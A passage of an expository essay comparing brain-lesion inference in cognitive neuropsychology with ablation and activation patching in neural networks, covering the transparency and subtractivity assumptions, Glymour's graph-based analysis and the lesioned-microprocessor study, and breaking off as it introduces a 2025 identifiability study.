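# Transparency and Subtractivity: Inferring Normal Function from Damaged Brains and Ablated Networks

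## Lesions, ablations and the inference they share

Cognitive neuropsychology studies people with impaired abilities, often after a stroke or a head injury, to learn how the normal mind works. Researchers studying artificial neural networks now also infer how an intact system works from the failures of a damaged one. They disable part of a trained network, see what the network can no longer do, and draw conclusions about what that part did before.

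Caramazza and Coltheart, in *Cognitive Neuropsychology twenty years on* (2006), trace the older of the two methods to nineteenth-century neurologists such as Carl Wernicke and Ludwig Lichtheim, who studied the different ways in which speech and reading break down after brain damage and drew diagrams of the language system to explain them. These neurologists also tried to find each part of their diagrams in the brain, and failed. After that failure and the rise of behaviourism, the field was neglected for about fifty years, until studies of reading and memory revived it in the 1960s and 1970s. Many of its modern practitioners seek only the functional architecture, which is the set of processing components and connections by which a system performs a task, described without regard to physical location.

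### Boxes, arrows and dissociations

Psychologists usually draw a functional architecture as a box-and-arrow model. Each box represents a component that does one processing job, and each arrow represents a pathway that carries one component's output to another. A standard example is the dual-route model of reading aloud. *Tracking orthographic learning in children with different profiles of reading difficulty* describes a version with six boxes. The first box identifies the printed letters. From there, the lexical route treats a known word as a whole. It finds the word in a store of spellings, then its meaning, then its sound in a store of pronunciations. The nonlexical route has a single box, which converts letters and groups of letters into sounds by rule. Both routes end in a buffer that holds the sounds until the reader speaks them.

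After brain damage, some people can read familiar words aloud without trouble but cannot pronounce an invented word such as "lerm". Neuropsychologists call this condition phonological dyslexia, and they call the pattern, in which one task is impaired and another is spared, a dissociation. Ghuman, Fiez and Boring (2026), in *The reading brain*, explain how the dual-route model accounts for it. An invented word has no entry in the store of spellings, so the reader can only pronounce it by using the rules of the nonlexical route. If that route is damaged, the reader cannot pronounce invented words but can still read familiar ones by the lexical route. The whole field depends on the reverse inference that if one ability can fail while another survives, the normal reader had some component that the first ability needs and the second can do without.

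This inference may be wrong, because invented words might just be harder to read. The psychologist Tim Shallice gave the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, from which nobody would conclude that the brain has a separate system for each. So neuropsychologists look for a second patient with the opposite pattern, which in reading is found in surface dyslexia. People with this condition can still use the rules, but they fail on words that break them, and may pronounce "yacht" as it is spelled, with a "ch" in the middle. Together, the two conditions form a double dissociation, which is hard to explain by difficulty because each task would have to be harder than the other.

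Damage to a single system can hardly produce what looks like a double dissociation unless the comparison is careless. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), describes such a case from Shallice. Performance on task I holds up under mild damage and then collapses, while performance on task II declines steadily. To use illustrative numbers, a patient with mild damage might score 95 on task I and 70 on task II, while a patient with severe damage might score 30 and 50. Each patient does better on a different task, yet they differ only in how much of the same system they have lost. The clue is that the second patient scores lower on both tasks. It is therefore safer to compare the patients with each other on each task, and to require that the first score higher on task I and the second score higher on task II. Different amounts of damage to one system cannot produce this pattern, provided that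 more damage never improves performance on either task.

A dissociation can also overturn an established theory. The dominant model of memory in the 1960s held that information could reach long-term memory only through short-term memory. This fitted the patient HM, who could still repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory after surgeons removed parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain. But KF, a man with a head injury, could recall only the first of two digits and still scored normally on a test of learning new pairs of items, which the model could not explain. When Elizabeth Warrington told her colleague Shallice about the case, he at first thought it was theoretically impossible. The evidence led the field towards models with a second route into long-term memory.

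Davies insists that a double dissociation supports separate components but doesn't prove them. The support comes from inference to the best available explanation, as it does for any theory, and someone may come up with a better explanation. In reading, for example, the dual-route model has a serious rival in the triangle model, which represents each word across many simple units. Experience adjusts the connections between them. Damage to the connections between spelling units and sound units gives phonological dyslexia, and damage to the units for meaning, or to their connections, gives surface dyslexia. So two rather different architectures account for the same patients. Those patients support the narrower claim that both models share, that normal readers have more than one way of getting from print to sound, but not every box in the dual-route diagram.

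### Four assumptions

Even the narrower claim needs some background to hold. In two papers of 1984 and 1986, Alfonso Caramazza set out what a researcher must assume in order to get from a patient's performance to the normal system. There are four assumptions:

- Fractionation: brain damage can impair one component and leave the others intact.
- Modularity: the mind consists of processing components that work somewhat independently.
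- Transparency: the damaged system is the normal one apart from a local change.
- Universality: all people without brain damage have the same functional architecture for a given task.

Universality matters because patients differ so much. Caramazza and Coltheart point out that if damage can affect each of *n* components and *m* pathways independently, there are 2^(m+n) possible patterns of damage. The dual-route model above, with six boxes and six arrows, allows 4,096. Two patients will rarely match, which is why the field prefers studies of single cases to group averages. A researcher can combine those cases into one theory only by assuming that all the patients had the same system before the damage.

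Fischer-Baum and Campana, in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology* (2017), note that brain imaging in healthy people also relies on modularity and universality, but only research on damaged systems needs transparency. Researchers usually assume transparency together with subtractivity, the assumption that damage can delete or weaken components and connections but cannot add new ones.

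Critics have complained that this reasoning is circular. McGeer (2007), in *Why neuroscience matters to cognitive neuropsychology*, reports their argument that researchers use the assumptions to interpret patients' behaviour, so they cannot also use that behaviour to justify the assumptions. Caramazza replied that every science interprets its data through theory, and that the method should be judged by whether it makes progress. Fischer-Baum and Campana offer a similar defence, pointing to results that other methods have since confirmed. This defence seems fair for the four assumptions together, but it supports transparency alone less well. A method can be right in most cases and still mislead in those where the damaged system has changed how it works, and researchers may not be able to identify those cases from behaviour alone.

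### Ablation and patching in a transformer

Much of the comparable work on networks concerns the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates which token comes next. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes its interior in terms of the residual stream, a long list of numbers for each token position that runs from the first layer to the last. Components take their input from the stream and add their output back into it.

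Two kinds of component do the work. An attention head moves information between positions. In "The capital of France is", a head at the final word might bring in information from "France". A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time and consists of many neurons. Each MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function, and adds a multiple of a fixed list of numbers back to the stream. Since every component adds, the final state at a given position is a plain sum:

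final stream = initial token representation + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLPs

At the end the network turns the stream at the last position into one score for each token in its vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. To get probabilities, the network raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Researchers often prefer to follow the logit difference between a correct and an incorrect answer, because the total cancels out:

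logit(Paris) − logit(Berlin) = ln [ p(Paris) / p(Berlin) ]

A logit difference of 3, for instance, means that the network gives "Paris" about twenty times the probability of "Berlin".

Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input, such as zero. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), Meyes, Lu and colleagues took the idea directly from neuroscience and silenced single units in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had two hidden layers, of 20 and 10 units, and classified 94.6% of test images correctly. Removing one unit cut overall accuracy by 44.5 percentage points and wiped out most of the network's ability to recognise 1, 4, 7 and 9. Removing another cut accuracy by 11.6 points, with by far the heaviest losses on the digit 1, a selective deficit that loosely resembles a patient's dissociation.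 A third unit made a difference of only 1.4 points. Without a fourth, overall accuracy fell by 25.4 points, but the network got better at recognising 5s. That improvement doesn't fit a simple picture in which each unit contributes some ability and removing the unit takes that ability away.

Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run of a network with the activation from another run. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with capital cities. The researcher first runs the network on "The capital of France is" and stores its internal activations. A second run, on "The capital of Germany is", produces "Berlin". In a third run, the researcher uses the Germany prompt again but replaces one component's activation with the stored one from the France run. If the output and the logit difference shift towards "Paris", that component carried information about the country, and the network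 used that information in its answer. Researchers repeat this for many components to try to find the ones that matter for the behaviour. Neuropsychology has no close equivalent, because nobody can copy the state of a brain region during one thought and insert it during another.

### One kind of experiment

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) explicitly treat lesions and ablations as one kind of experiment. Their formal description of an ablation needs only three variables: an input, an output, and a switch that records whether the experimenter has ablated the component. When the switch is off, the network produces its normal output. When it is on, the network should show the predicted deficit on the relevant inputs and behave normally on the rest. If it does, the researcher has evidence that the network uses the information the ablation was meant to remove, but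 not of how the network uses it, because no variable represents the content of that information. A patching experiment can show somewhat more about how, because it inserts particular content (France in place of Germany) and checks for the matching answer.

| | Brain lesion | Network ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | A region of brain tissue, through illness, injury or surgery | A chosen head, neuron or layer, through an overwritten output |
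| Measurement | A patient's scores on several tasks, against those of healthy people | Accuracy or logit difference, against the same network intact |
| Conclusion | The normal mind has a component that the failed task needs | The normal network uses that component for the failed behaviour |

The network researcher generally has the easier job. Geiger and colleagues stress that researchers can measure and alter a network's internal variables with perfect precision, which nobody can do with a brain. Universality also matters less, because researchers can compare the damaged network with the intact one on exactly the same inputs, and they need to ask whether other networks are alike only if they want to generalise. The advantage is less clear for fractionation. An experimenter can switch off any single neuron, but Millière and Buckner warn that networks often spread one concept over many neurons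 and use one neuron for several concepts, so removing a neuron may disturb several functions without eliminating any of them.

Transparency is no easier to establish in a network than in a brain. When a researcher ablates an attention head, every later component that draws on the residual stream receives a changed input and may respond differently. The drop in the logit difference then reflects both the loss of the head and the response of everything after it. A neuropsychologist who tests a patient months after a stroke has the same difficulty on a longer timescale. Both researchers observe a damaged system to learn about the intact one, so they need to know what must be true of a brain or a network for its failures to reveal how it normally works.

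## What transparency and subtractivity say

In 1984 Caramazza described a way the inference from damaged to normal minds could fail. The parts that survive damage might do the old job in a different way, through a "de novo organization of the remaining components". A patient's performance would then have no transparent relation to the normal system, and research on patients would be irrelevant to normal cognition. In 1986 he defined transparency as the assumption that rules out such reorganization. It holds that a person with brain damage has the same basic cognitive system as anyone else, except for "local" changes caused by the damage.

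Fischer-Baum and Campana quote both passages, along with Coltheart's 2001 definition of subtractivity. Coltheart worded his in terms of diagrams, in which damage "can impair or delete existing boxes or arrows" but cannot introduce new ones.

The two definitions overlap but are not equivalent. Read literally, Caramazza's wording allows a small addition, since a patient with one new arrow in the diagram would still differ from other people only locally. Coltheart's wording excludes the new arrow, but it allows damage to one box to weaken every other box, which would not be a local change.

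Both definitions are about the functional architecture, not brain tissue. If a region on the right side of the brain took over the job of a damaged region on the left and did it in the same way, the architecture would not change. Fischer-Baum and Campana therefore find it odd that critics cite reorganised brains as evidence against the assumption. The critics would also have to show that the reorganised brain performs different functions.

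### The inference in symbols

Caramazza (1992), in *Is Cognitive Neuropsychology Possible?*, put the reasoning into a short notation. Kosslyn and Intriligator (1992), in *Is Cognitive Neuropsychology Plausible?*, spelled it out in a critical reply:

- P is normal performance, and M is the normal cognitive system.
- P* is impaired performance, and M* is a model of the damaged cognitive system.
- L is a functional lesion, meaning a change to some component of the functional architecture. It is not the same thing as damaged tissue, which may disturb several components at once.
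- The arrow → means "is used to infer".

The argument then has three lines:

P* → M*

M* = M + L

therefore P* → M + L

L stands for a change, and if subtractivity holds, that change is always a loss, so the plus sign is used as it is when adding a negative number. In the dual-route model of reading, for example, M has six boxes. If L is the loss of the box that converts letters into sounds by rule, M* is the same model without that box, and P* is the performance of a patient who can read "yacht" but not "lerm".

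The researcher knows neither M nor L, so one patient gives one equation with two unknowns. More patients don't remove the problem. If universality holds, they share the same M, but each has a different functional lesion, so *n* patients give *n* equations with *n* + 1 unknowns. Without some limit on L, the researcher could make any theory of the normal system fit any patient by choosing a suitable L.

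Under subtractivity, damage can only delete or weaken components, so every component still at work in a patient must also belong to the normal system. KF, for example, could learn new pairs of items although he could barely repeat two digits. His case counted against the memory models of the 1960s only because researchers assumed that healthy people also have the route he used into long-term memory. If the injury had created that route, the case would not have been evidence about normal memory. As Davies puts it, a theory of the normal system gains support to the extent that it can explain each patient's pattern by subtraction.

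In an ablation experiment the researcher chooses L, so only M is unknown, provided that nothing outside the ablated part has changed.

### Three claims under one name

For P* to reveal M, three things have to be true, and the word "transparency" often covers all of them:

- Subtractivity: damage creates no new components or connections, so L only takes away.
- Locality: the surviving components work as they did before, so the M in M + L is the M of a healthy person.
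- Constant strategy: the patient goes about the task in the normal way, so performance reflects the loss and not a new method.

An invented case shows how subtractivity can hold when transparency fails. Suppose people do mental arithmetic with two components. A store of multiplication facts supplies 6 × 7 = 42 directly, and an adder works out sums such as 38 + 47. Healthy adults score about 98% on both kinds of problem. A stroke deletes the store and adds nothing, so subtractivity holds however the patient then performs.

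| After the loss of the store | Multiplication | Addition | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adder and the patient's strategy stay the same | 5% | 98% | Multiplication needs a component that addition does not (correct) |
| The adder used to receive a background signal from the store, and without it often forgets to carry | 5% | 50% | One component does both jobs (wrong) |
| The patient works out 6 × 7 by adding 7 six times | 95% | 98% | The damage spared the normal means of multiplying (wrong) |

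Locality fails in the middle row, and constant strategy fails in the last. Response times would probably reveal the repeated addition, since adding 7 six times takes much longer than remembering 42, but accuracy scores would not. Davies points out that a compensatory strategy may only use intact components in a new way, so it does not by itself cast doubt on subtractivity.

Coltheart (2017), in *The assumptions of cognitive neuropsychology*, treats transparency and subtractivity as one assumption, and Fischer-Baum and Campana follow him. On their definition, damage violates the assumption only if it leaves the patient with functions substantially different from those of healthy people. A patient who falls back on a pathway that healthy people have but seldom use does not violate it. This makes the assumption much easier to defend but less useful, because the patient who multiplies by repeated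 addition satisfies it completely and the patient's accuracy score is still misleading. It is clearer to keep "subtractivity" for the claim that damage adds nothing, and "transparency" for the larger claim that the damaged system's performance reveals the normal one.

### Patient NG

Caramazza's 1992 paper applied the method to NG, a left-handed woman with damage to the white matter of the left parietal lobe and to part of the left basal ganglia, deep in the brain. NG neglected the ends of words, so she tended to miss or misread the last few letters of a word like "planet". She made these errors at the bottom of words that ran down the page, and on the left in mirror writing, where words end on the left. She also lost the final letters when someone spelled a word aloud to her, and her own spelling, spoken or written, tended to go wrong at the end. Moore and Demeyere (2020), reviewing the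 case in *Dissociating Spatial Attention from Neglect Dyslexia*, note that she could nevertheless name every letter of a printed word and then misread the word as a whole.

To account for this, Caramazza proposed that normal word recognition has three levels:

- A feature map represents edges by their position on the retina.
- A letter-shape map represents the shapes of the letters and their arrangement in the stimulus.
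- A grapheme description represents abstract letter identities in order. It is the same for "planet" in capitals, in mirror writing or spelled aloud.

Damage to one side of the feature map or the letter-shape map should produce errors that stay on one physical side. A reader who misses the right side of ordinary words would then miss the beginning of a word in mirror writing, because that is what appears on the right. NG went on missing the end. Caramazza drew four conclusions from this and similar results:

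- Her impairment lies at a level that specifies the identity and order of letters, and not their particular shapes.
- The representation at that level is word-centred, meaning that it is laid out from the beginning of the word to its end, however the word appears.
- A stimulus-centred representation exists as well, because other patients always neglect the left side of what they see, and so miss different parts of a word in normal and in mirror writing.
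- Her damage affects the right half of the grapheme description.

Here, M is the three-level system, L is the damage to the right half of the grapheme description, and P* is her pattern of errors.

Kosslyn and Intriligator reply that none of this necessarily follows, because the fault might lie in how NG processed words rather than how she represented them. NG had parietal damage, and the parietal lobes help to direct attention and compute spatial properties such as distance. Readers apparently take in a word's letters one after another from the beginning. If NG underestimated how far she had to scan, she would stop too soon and miss the end of the word, whichever direction it was written in. She could still name single letters because that does not require scanning the whole word.

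Faulty scanning of a page cannot explain NG's errors on words she only heard. They suggest that she pictured the word as she listened and scanned the picture with the same faulty estimate. She may also have pictured words before spelling them, as healthy people report doing with difficult ones. They cite a brain-imaging study in which visual imagery activated the primary visual cortex. That area is laid out like the retina, so this explanation does not need a word-centred representation.

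They also offer an explanation based on capacity. Some process may allocate effort to tasks that people carry out in sequence. If the damage weakened that process, NG would have allocated too little effort to reach the end of the word.

Response times might have helped decide between these explanations, but Caramazza and his colleague Argye Hillis apparently did not record any. If NG had taken longer and longer over each letter as she wrote a word, that would have suggested she was running out of capacity. If she had needed more time to read words with widely spaced letters, that would have pointed to scanning.

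Most of this dispute is about M and L rather than transparency. Both sides could accept that M* = M + L, because a weakened scanning process and damage to a grapheme description are both losses within an existing system. The imagery explanation is the exception, because under it NG changed strategy and pictured ordinary words that a healthy person would spell without a picture.

Later patients have settled part of the dispute. Kosslyn and Intriligator objected that people who always neglect the left side neglect it in everything they see, so their errors reveal nothing specific about words. *Neglect dyslexia with a stimulus-centred deficit and without visuospatial neglect* describes a patient, RR, who neglected the leftmost letter of words even in mirror writing, but neglected nothing in rows of objects or geometric symbols. The objection therefore does not apply to RR, whose errors support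 Caramazza's stimulus-centred level. Caramazza's claim that NG's damage was to a representation of letters is less well supported, because one of his own figures shows that she also neglected the right half of some objects.

Moore and Demeyere's own patient, CD, resembled NG more closely. He was a 77-year-old man who could name all the letters in a word and then misread it. He misread the right side of words, but on other tests he neglected the left side of objects. Neither visual crowding nor how long a word was visible affected how often he misread. A general fault in directing attention can hardly explain errors on opposite sides, and if CD had been running out of time, seeing words for longer should have helped.

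These results give Caramazza only qualified support. He and Hillis had described this kind of reading error as visual neglect that acts on stored representations, but Moore and Demeyere doubt that the reading disorder and visual neglect are so closely related. CD's stroke was also on the opposite side of the brain from NG's damage, and a scanning fault specific to reading could still explain both patients' errors.

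### Strong and weak cognitive neuropsychology

Kosslyn and Intriligator call Caramazza's treatment of NG an example of strong cognitive neuropsychology, which tries to infer the structure of normal processing from patterns of behaviour after damage. They accept what they call weak cognitive neuropsychology, in which the same behaviour constrains theories that researchers also test in other ways. NG's errors can rule out a theory of reading that could not produce them under any plausible damage, but they cannot single out the three-level model from the theories that remain. The strong approach was common at the time. In a randomly chosen volume of *Cognitive Neuropsychology*, Kosslyn and Intriligator judged that five of the ten patient studies clearly took it.

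They would add two other kinds of evidence, knowledge of the brain and explicit computer models. One of their examples is a neural network that Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski trained to work out the shape of a surface from its shading. The network developed units that were sensitive to where lines end. Damage to those units would presumably impair the perception of shape from shading, but a researcher who saw only that impairment would probably never guess that the ends of lines were involved. Naming a component after the task that fails without it can therefore be misleading about what the component does.

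The weak approach needs some assumption like fractionation or transparency, although Kosslyn and Intriligator say that only the strong approach does. They support their view with their patient RV, whose slow responses to complex shapes they attribute to intact components interacting in an unusual way. Caramazza had objected that if damage creates new functions, patients cannot even constrain theories of normal cognition. Kosslyn and Intriligator answer that new functions arise from what survives, and that researchers could predict them by damaging a computer model. This is reasonable, but it replaces transparency with the assumption that the model responds to damage as the brain does. A patient's performance can count for or against a theory of M only if the researcher has some account of how M turns into M*. Transparency is the simplest account available, and a good computer model might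 be a better one.

### The pragmatic defence

Caramazza defended the method on pragmatic grounds, saying it should be judged by its progress, and did not argue that logic guarantees transparency. He observed that deficits are often highly specific and fall into coherent patterns, and that studying those patterns seems to produce interesting results. He also argued that data leave more than one theory open in every science.

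Kosslyn and Intriligator reply that the difference between physics and neuropsychology is one of degree. A person can break their neck by slipping in the shower or falling off a tightrope, but the two are not equally dangerous. In some branches of physics it is hard to think of even one plausible rival explanation for a result, whereas they found several for NG's results. Physicists also have a theory of what their instruments measure, while neuropsychologists often cannot be sure whether accuracy, speed or something else is the right measure of an ability. For example, Caramazza and Hillis concluded in another study that the brain represents verbs in a separate structure. That conclusion would have been in doubt if they had timed their patients and found abnormally slow responses to nouns.

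Even a coherent pattern of deficits is not enough to infer how the normal system works. Two abilities might fail together because they share a component, because both need a lot of activation, or because both depend on blood that flows through the damaged area. Chater and Ganis (1991) similarly concluded that double dissociations imply little about the structure of the underlying system unless researchers also consider neurobiological data.

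The most persuasive version of the pragmatic defence relies on agreement between methods. Fischer-Baum and Campana argue that if damage usually created new kinds of function, it would be hard to explain why other methods have so often supported conclusions drawn from patients. This agreement is good evidence that damaged systems often resemble normal ones closely enough to be informative. But relying on it concedes a good deal to the critics, because if researchers trust a conclusion because studies of healthy people agree with it, the support for it no longer comes from patients alone. To judge how reliable the method is, one would also need to know how many conclusions from patients other methods have contradicted. Past agreement is also least helpful for a new conclusion that no other method has tested.

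Kosslyn and Intriligator show that NG's errors are compatible with several theories, but they do not show that any of their own explanations is correct. They mostly proposed measurements that others might make. Their argument undermines the claim that behaviour after damage can establish a theory, but that behaviour is still evidence that any theory must explain.

Specialists in the field have largely sided with Caramazza. Coltheart reviewed the four assumptions in 2017 and concluded that all of them remain defensible. In *Theoretical and methodological issues for twenty-first century cognitive neuropsychology*, their introduction to the same journal issue, Mahon and Costa wrote that the field's methods and logic "have not required substantial revision". The issue grew out of a workshop in Caramazza's honour, so its contributors were likely to be sympathetic.

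Fewer researchers now use the method. Medina and Fischer-Baum (2017), in *Single-case cognitive neuropsychology in the age of big data*, blame practical obstacles and career incentives more than faulty logic. Testing a single case can take months or years and typically yields one publication, and some journals no longer accept such studies. In a later talk, *What is Cognitive Neuropsychology Good For?*, Caramazza credited the approach with significant insights but admitted that progress had been slow.

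Coltheart equates transparency with subtractivity, so in defending transparency he defends only the claim that damage adds nothing new. Even if that claim were true of every patient ever studied, researchers could still misread many of them because a surviving component had changed how it worked or the patient had found another way to do the task.

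## What deletion alone can and cannot reveal

Even if subtractivity always holds, so that every patient has the normal system with some parts missing or weakened, it is not obvious how much of that system researchers could work out from patients alone. When the philosopher Clark Glymour took up this question in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology* (1994), neuropsychologists were arguing over whether double dissociations were better evidence than other patterns, and whether to study groups or single cases. Glymour treated the question as a mathematical problem and asked which architectures any possible method could tell apart, given an unlimited supply of patients.

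### Architectures as graphs

Glymour represents a functional architecture as a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. Some points are inputs, such as a heard word, and some are outputs, such as speech. The points in between are processing components that nobody can observe directly. A capacity links an input to an output, as in repeating a word one has just heard. Each patient's profile lists the capacities the patient still has.

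He makes seven assumptions:

- A1: The graph has no loops, so a component's output never finds its way back to that component.
- A2: A person either performs a task normally or does not, with nothing in between.
- A3: All healthy people have the same graph.
- A4: A patient's graph is the normal graph with some points or arrows deleted.
- A5: An output that no process has activated counts as a failure.
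- A6: A capacity needs every path that leads from its input to its output in the normal graph, so the loss of one path is enough to lose the capacity.
- A7: Every possible pattern of deletion eventually turns up in some patient.

A3 is universality. A4 is an exact form of subtractivity, which says that every damaged architecture is a subgraph of the normal one, meaning a graph made by deleting parts of it. Glymour's calculations also assume that a capacity survives whenever all its paths survive, which is a version of locality. He therefore grants researchers much more than subtractivity. A7 is especially generous, since the dual-route model of reading alone allows 4,096 patterns of damage. A6 leaves out backup routes, but Glymour notes that if any one path were enough for a capacity, the architecture would be harder to identify.

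Even with all this, researchers can rarely be certain, because the next patient might have a profile that nobody has seen before. Glymour therefore sets a lower standard. A method succeeds if it eventually reaches the right answer and keeps giving it, whichever architecture is true and whatever order the patients arrive in. The researcher doesn't need to know when this has happened.

### Four separate routes or one shared component

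Glymour's main example has two inputs and two outputs. The inputs could be heard and printed words, and the outputs speech and writing. This gives four capacities: repeating a heard word, writing it down, reading a printed word aloud, and copying it.

In one possible architecture, each capacity has its own route. Damage can remove any combination of the four, so all 2^4 = 16 profiles can occur, including the normal one. In another, both inputs feed a single shared component, which feeds both outputs. That architecture allows only 10 profiles:

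| Capacities that remain | What the damage removed |
|---|---|
| All four | Nothing |
| Repeating, dictation | Arrow from printed words |
| Reading aloud, copying | Arrow from heard words |
| Repeating, reading aloud | Arrow to writing |
| Dictation, copying | Arrow to speech |
| Repeating only | Arrows from printed words and to writing |
| Dictation only | Arrows from printed words and to speech |
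| Reading aloud only | Arrows from heard words and to writing |
| Copying only | Arrows from heard words and to speech |
| None | The shared component |

It excludes the four profiles in which a patient loses exactly one capacity. It also excludes a patient who can only repeat and copy, and a patient who can only write from dictation and read aloud.

A single patient who can repeat and copy but can do neither of the other tasks is enough to rule out the shared component. If there were one, repeating would require it, the arrow from heard words and the arrow to speech. Copying would require it, the arrow from printed words and the arrow to writing. All five parts would therefore have to be intact, and the patient should be able to do all four tasks.

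A double dissociation would not have settled the matter. In the shared architecture, all four capacities depend on one component, yet any two can dissociate in both directions. For example, one patient may only be able to repeat and another only to copy. Glymour agrees with Caramazza that what matters is which complete profiles occur.

Glymour also gives a procedure that meets his standard. The researcher chooses an architecture that allows every profile seen so far, unless a more restrictive one on the list also does. In this example, the researcher chooses the shared component until a profile it excludes appears, and then switches. If the shared component is real, the researcher is right from the start, although no number of patients can prove it. He adds four intermediate architectures to the list, each allowing one extra profile, and the procedure works for all six.

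### Structure that no profile reveals

The procedure fails when two architectures allow exactly the same profiles. Suppose the shared component is two components in a row, one that recognises the word and one that prepares the response. Deleting either, or the arrow between them, abolishes all four capacities, just as deleting a single component would. Both versions allow the same 10 profiles, so no patient can reveal which is correct.

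A theorist can also replace any box in a diagram with a whole network without changing any of the predictions, as long as every input to the network can reach every output. The number of ways to insert extra components between a set of inputs and one output grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Bub and Bub suggested that patients could reveal the entire graph if every component had some capacity of its own. A task that required recognising a word without saying or writing it, such as pointing to a picture, might separate the two stages. Glymour agrees with the reasoning but calls the condition extraordinarily optimistic. This limit still seems tolerable, because a researcher who infers a shared component is right that the four tasks converge somewhere and only lacks knowledge of what happens inside that component.

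### Partial damage

In Glymour's basic scheme, a part either works or is gone. Subtractivity also allows damage to weaken a part, which undermines the inference far more. Shallice and others thought of each component as a network of many simple units, in which partial damage might destroy a demanding capacity but spare an easier one.

The patient who can repeat and copy is now much less informative. Reading aloud and dictation both require converting between sound and spelling, which may well be harder than repeating or copying. If it is, mild damage to a shared component would abolish only those two capacities. Similarly, Glymour shows that a patient can lose just one of the four capacities if it makes the greatest demands on the shared component. He concludes that "even simple discovery problems appear hopeless" unless researchers already know which capacities demand the most of each component.

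Shallice had hoped that double dissociations would get round the problem. They do if the tasks share a single component, but not if they share two. Glymour imagines that naming a rectangle and naming an oval both use the same two components, which differ in the shape they find easier. With some invented numbers:

| | Working capacity needed in component 1 | Working capacity needed in component 2 |
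|---|---|---|
| To name a rectangle | 40% | 70% |
| To name an oval | 70% | 40% |

A patient whose first component works at 50% can name rectangles but not ovals, and a patient whose second component works at 50% can name ovals but not rectangles. This is a perfect double dissociation, even though the two tasks use exactly the same components. It shows that there is more than one component, but it doesn't show that either task can be done without one of them.

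Chater and Ganis, in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, found something similar in an electronic circuit of the kind that stores a single bit in computer memory. The circuit can either repeat a stream of *a*s and *b*s as they arrive or hold on to one letter and ignore the rest. They damaged it in 30 different ways. Five lesions abolished only repetition, nine abolished only holding, and 16 abolished both. The circuit consists of four logic gates and three inverters and does not divide into a part for each task, but a neuropsychologist who saw these results would probably propose one module for repeating and another for holding.

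Their example also suggests that Glymour's remedy may not be enough, because a researcher who knows exactly which task was harder could still misread the damage. A gate that combines two signals can fail by getting stuck on, getting stuck off or not responding to one of its inputs. Failures that produce the same number of wrong outputs can affect the two tasks very differently.

Glymour did not think neuropsychology was futile, but he thought researchers who accept that damage can be partial must make a good case about how much each task demands of each component. Experiments with healthy people could supply some of the evidence, for instance by showing which task suffers most under time pressure. But that measures a task's overall difficulty, which is the same for rectangles and ovals in the example above.

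### When a loss adds an ability

Under Glymour's assumptions, a patient can never do something that a healthy person cannot. He ensures this by leaving out inhibitory connections, which make the component they lead to less active. He says that injuries could produce new capacities if there were such connections, and that someone should investigate this possibility.

For example, in a network of three components, A detects a stimulus, B inhibits C, and C produces a response. A excites both B and C. Each active excitatory connection adds 1 to C's input, each active inhibitory connection subtracts 1, and C responds if the total is at least 1.

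| Network | C's input when the stimulus appears | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 − 1 = 0 | No |
| Without B | 1 | Yes |
| Without the connection from A to C | −1 | No |
| Without A | 0 | No |

The network without B is a subgraph of the intact one, so subtractivity holds completely. Yet it responds to the stimulus, which the intact network never does. Brains can lose inhibition in a similar way. One of Chater and Ganis's lesions also gave their circuit a new behaviour: it swapped the a's and b's in its input, turning "aabab" into "bbaba". Inhibition may also explain why the digit-recognising network that Meyes and colleagues studied got better at 5s when they silenced one of its units.

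Subtractivity therefore guarantees that a patient's surviving components belong to the normal system, but the patient may still have abilities that healthy people lack. The connection from A to C existed before the damage, although no test of a healthy person's responses to the stimulus would have revealed it. A researcher who overlooks this difference between components and abilities could wrongly conclude that the patient has grown a new connection, or that healthy people can also make the response.

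### A lesioned microprocessor

Glymour also assumes that researchers already know which behaviours count as separate capacities. Jonas and Kording (2017) show how much depends on this assumption in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely, so the researchers could check their conclusions against how it actually works.

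The simulated chip had 3,510 transistors and only had to start three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording lesioned one transistor at a time by forcing its input high, which left it permanently switched on. If the system then failed to draw the first frame of a game, they counted that game as lost.

| Effect of the lesion | Transistors |
|---|---|
| No game lost | 1,565 |
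| One game lost | 186 |
| Two games lost | 200 |
| All three games lost | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

No part of the chip is specialised for any game, even though each of the 186 transistors in the second row is necessary for one game and unnecessary for the other two. On a map of the chip coloured by game, these transistors look much like specialised brain areas, but they make up simple devices such as adders, which any program can use. The pattern presumably arises because the games use these devices differently as they start up, and Jonas and Kording expect it not to carry over to other games.

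The lesion results were correct, since those transistors were necessary for those games under those conditions. But it would be a mistake to name a transistor after the game that fails without it. Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one piece of arithmetic. Neuropsychologists do try to isolate operations with narrow tasks, so the comparison is somewhat harsh on them. But they choose those tasks according to a theory of what the operations are, and if that theory is wrong, they could mislabel a brain region in the same way.

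The experiment isn't a pure test of subtractivity either. A transistor that is stuck on can no longer switch, but it also conducts when a healthy one would not. Some of the failures may therefore come from an extra signal rather than a missing one.

Language models seem to have an equivalent of the shared adder. Researchers often look for a circuit, a part of the network that accounts for some behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were consistent from one example of a task to the next but not specific to that task. In circuits made of individual neurons, ablating a task's own neurons did far more damage than ablating another task's, but few of the neurons recurred from one example to the next.

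### How many circuits explain one behaviour?

In a small artificial network, researchers can make every possible deletion themselves instead of waiting for patients. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to find out whether explanations of networks are identifiable, a statistical term meaning that only one answer fits the evidence.

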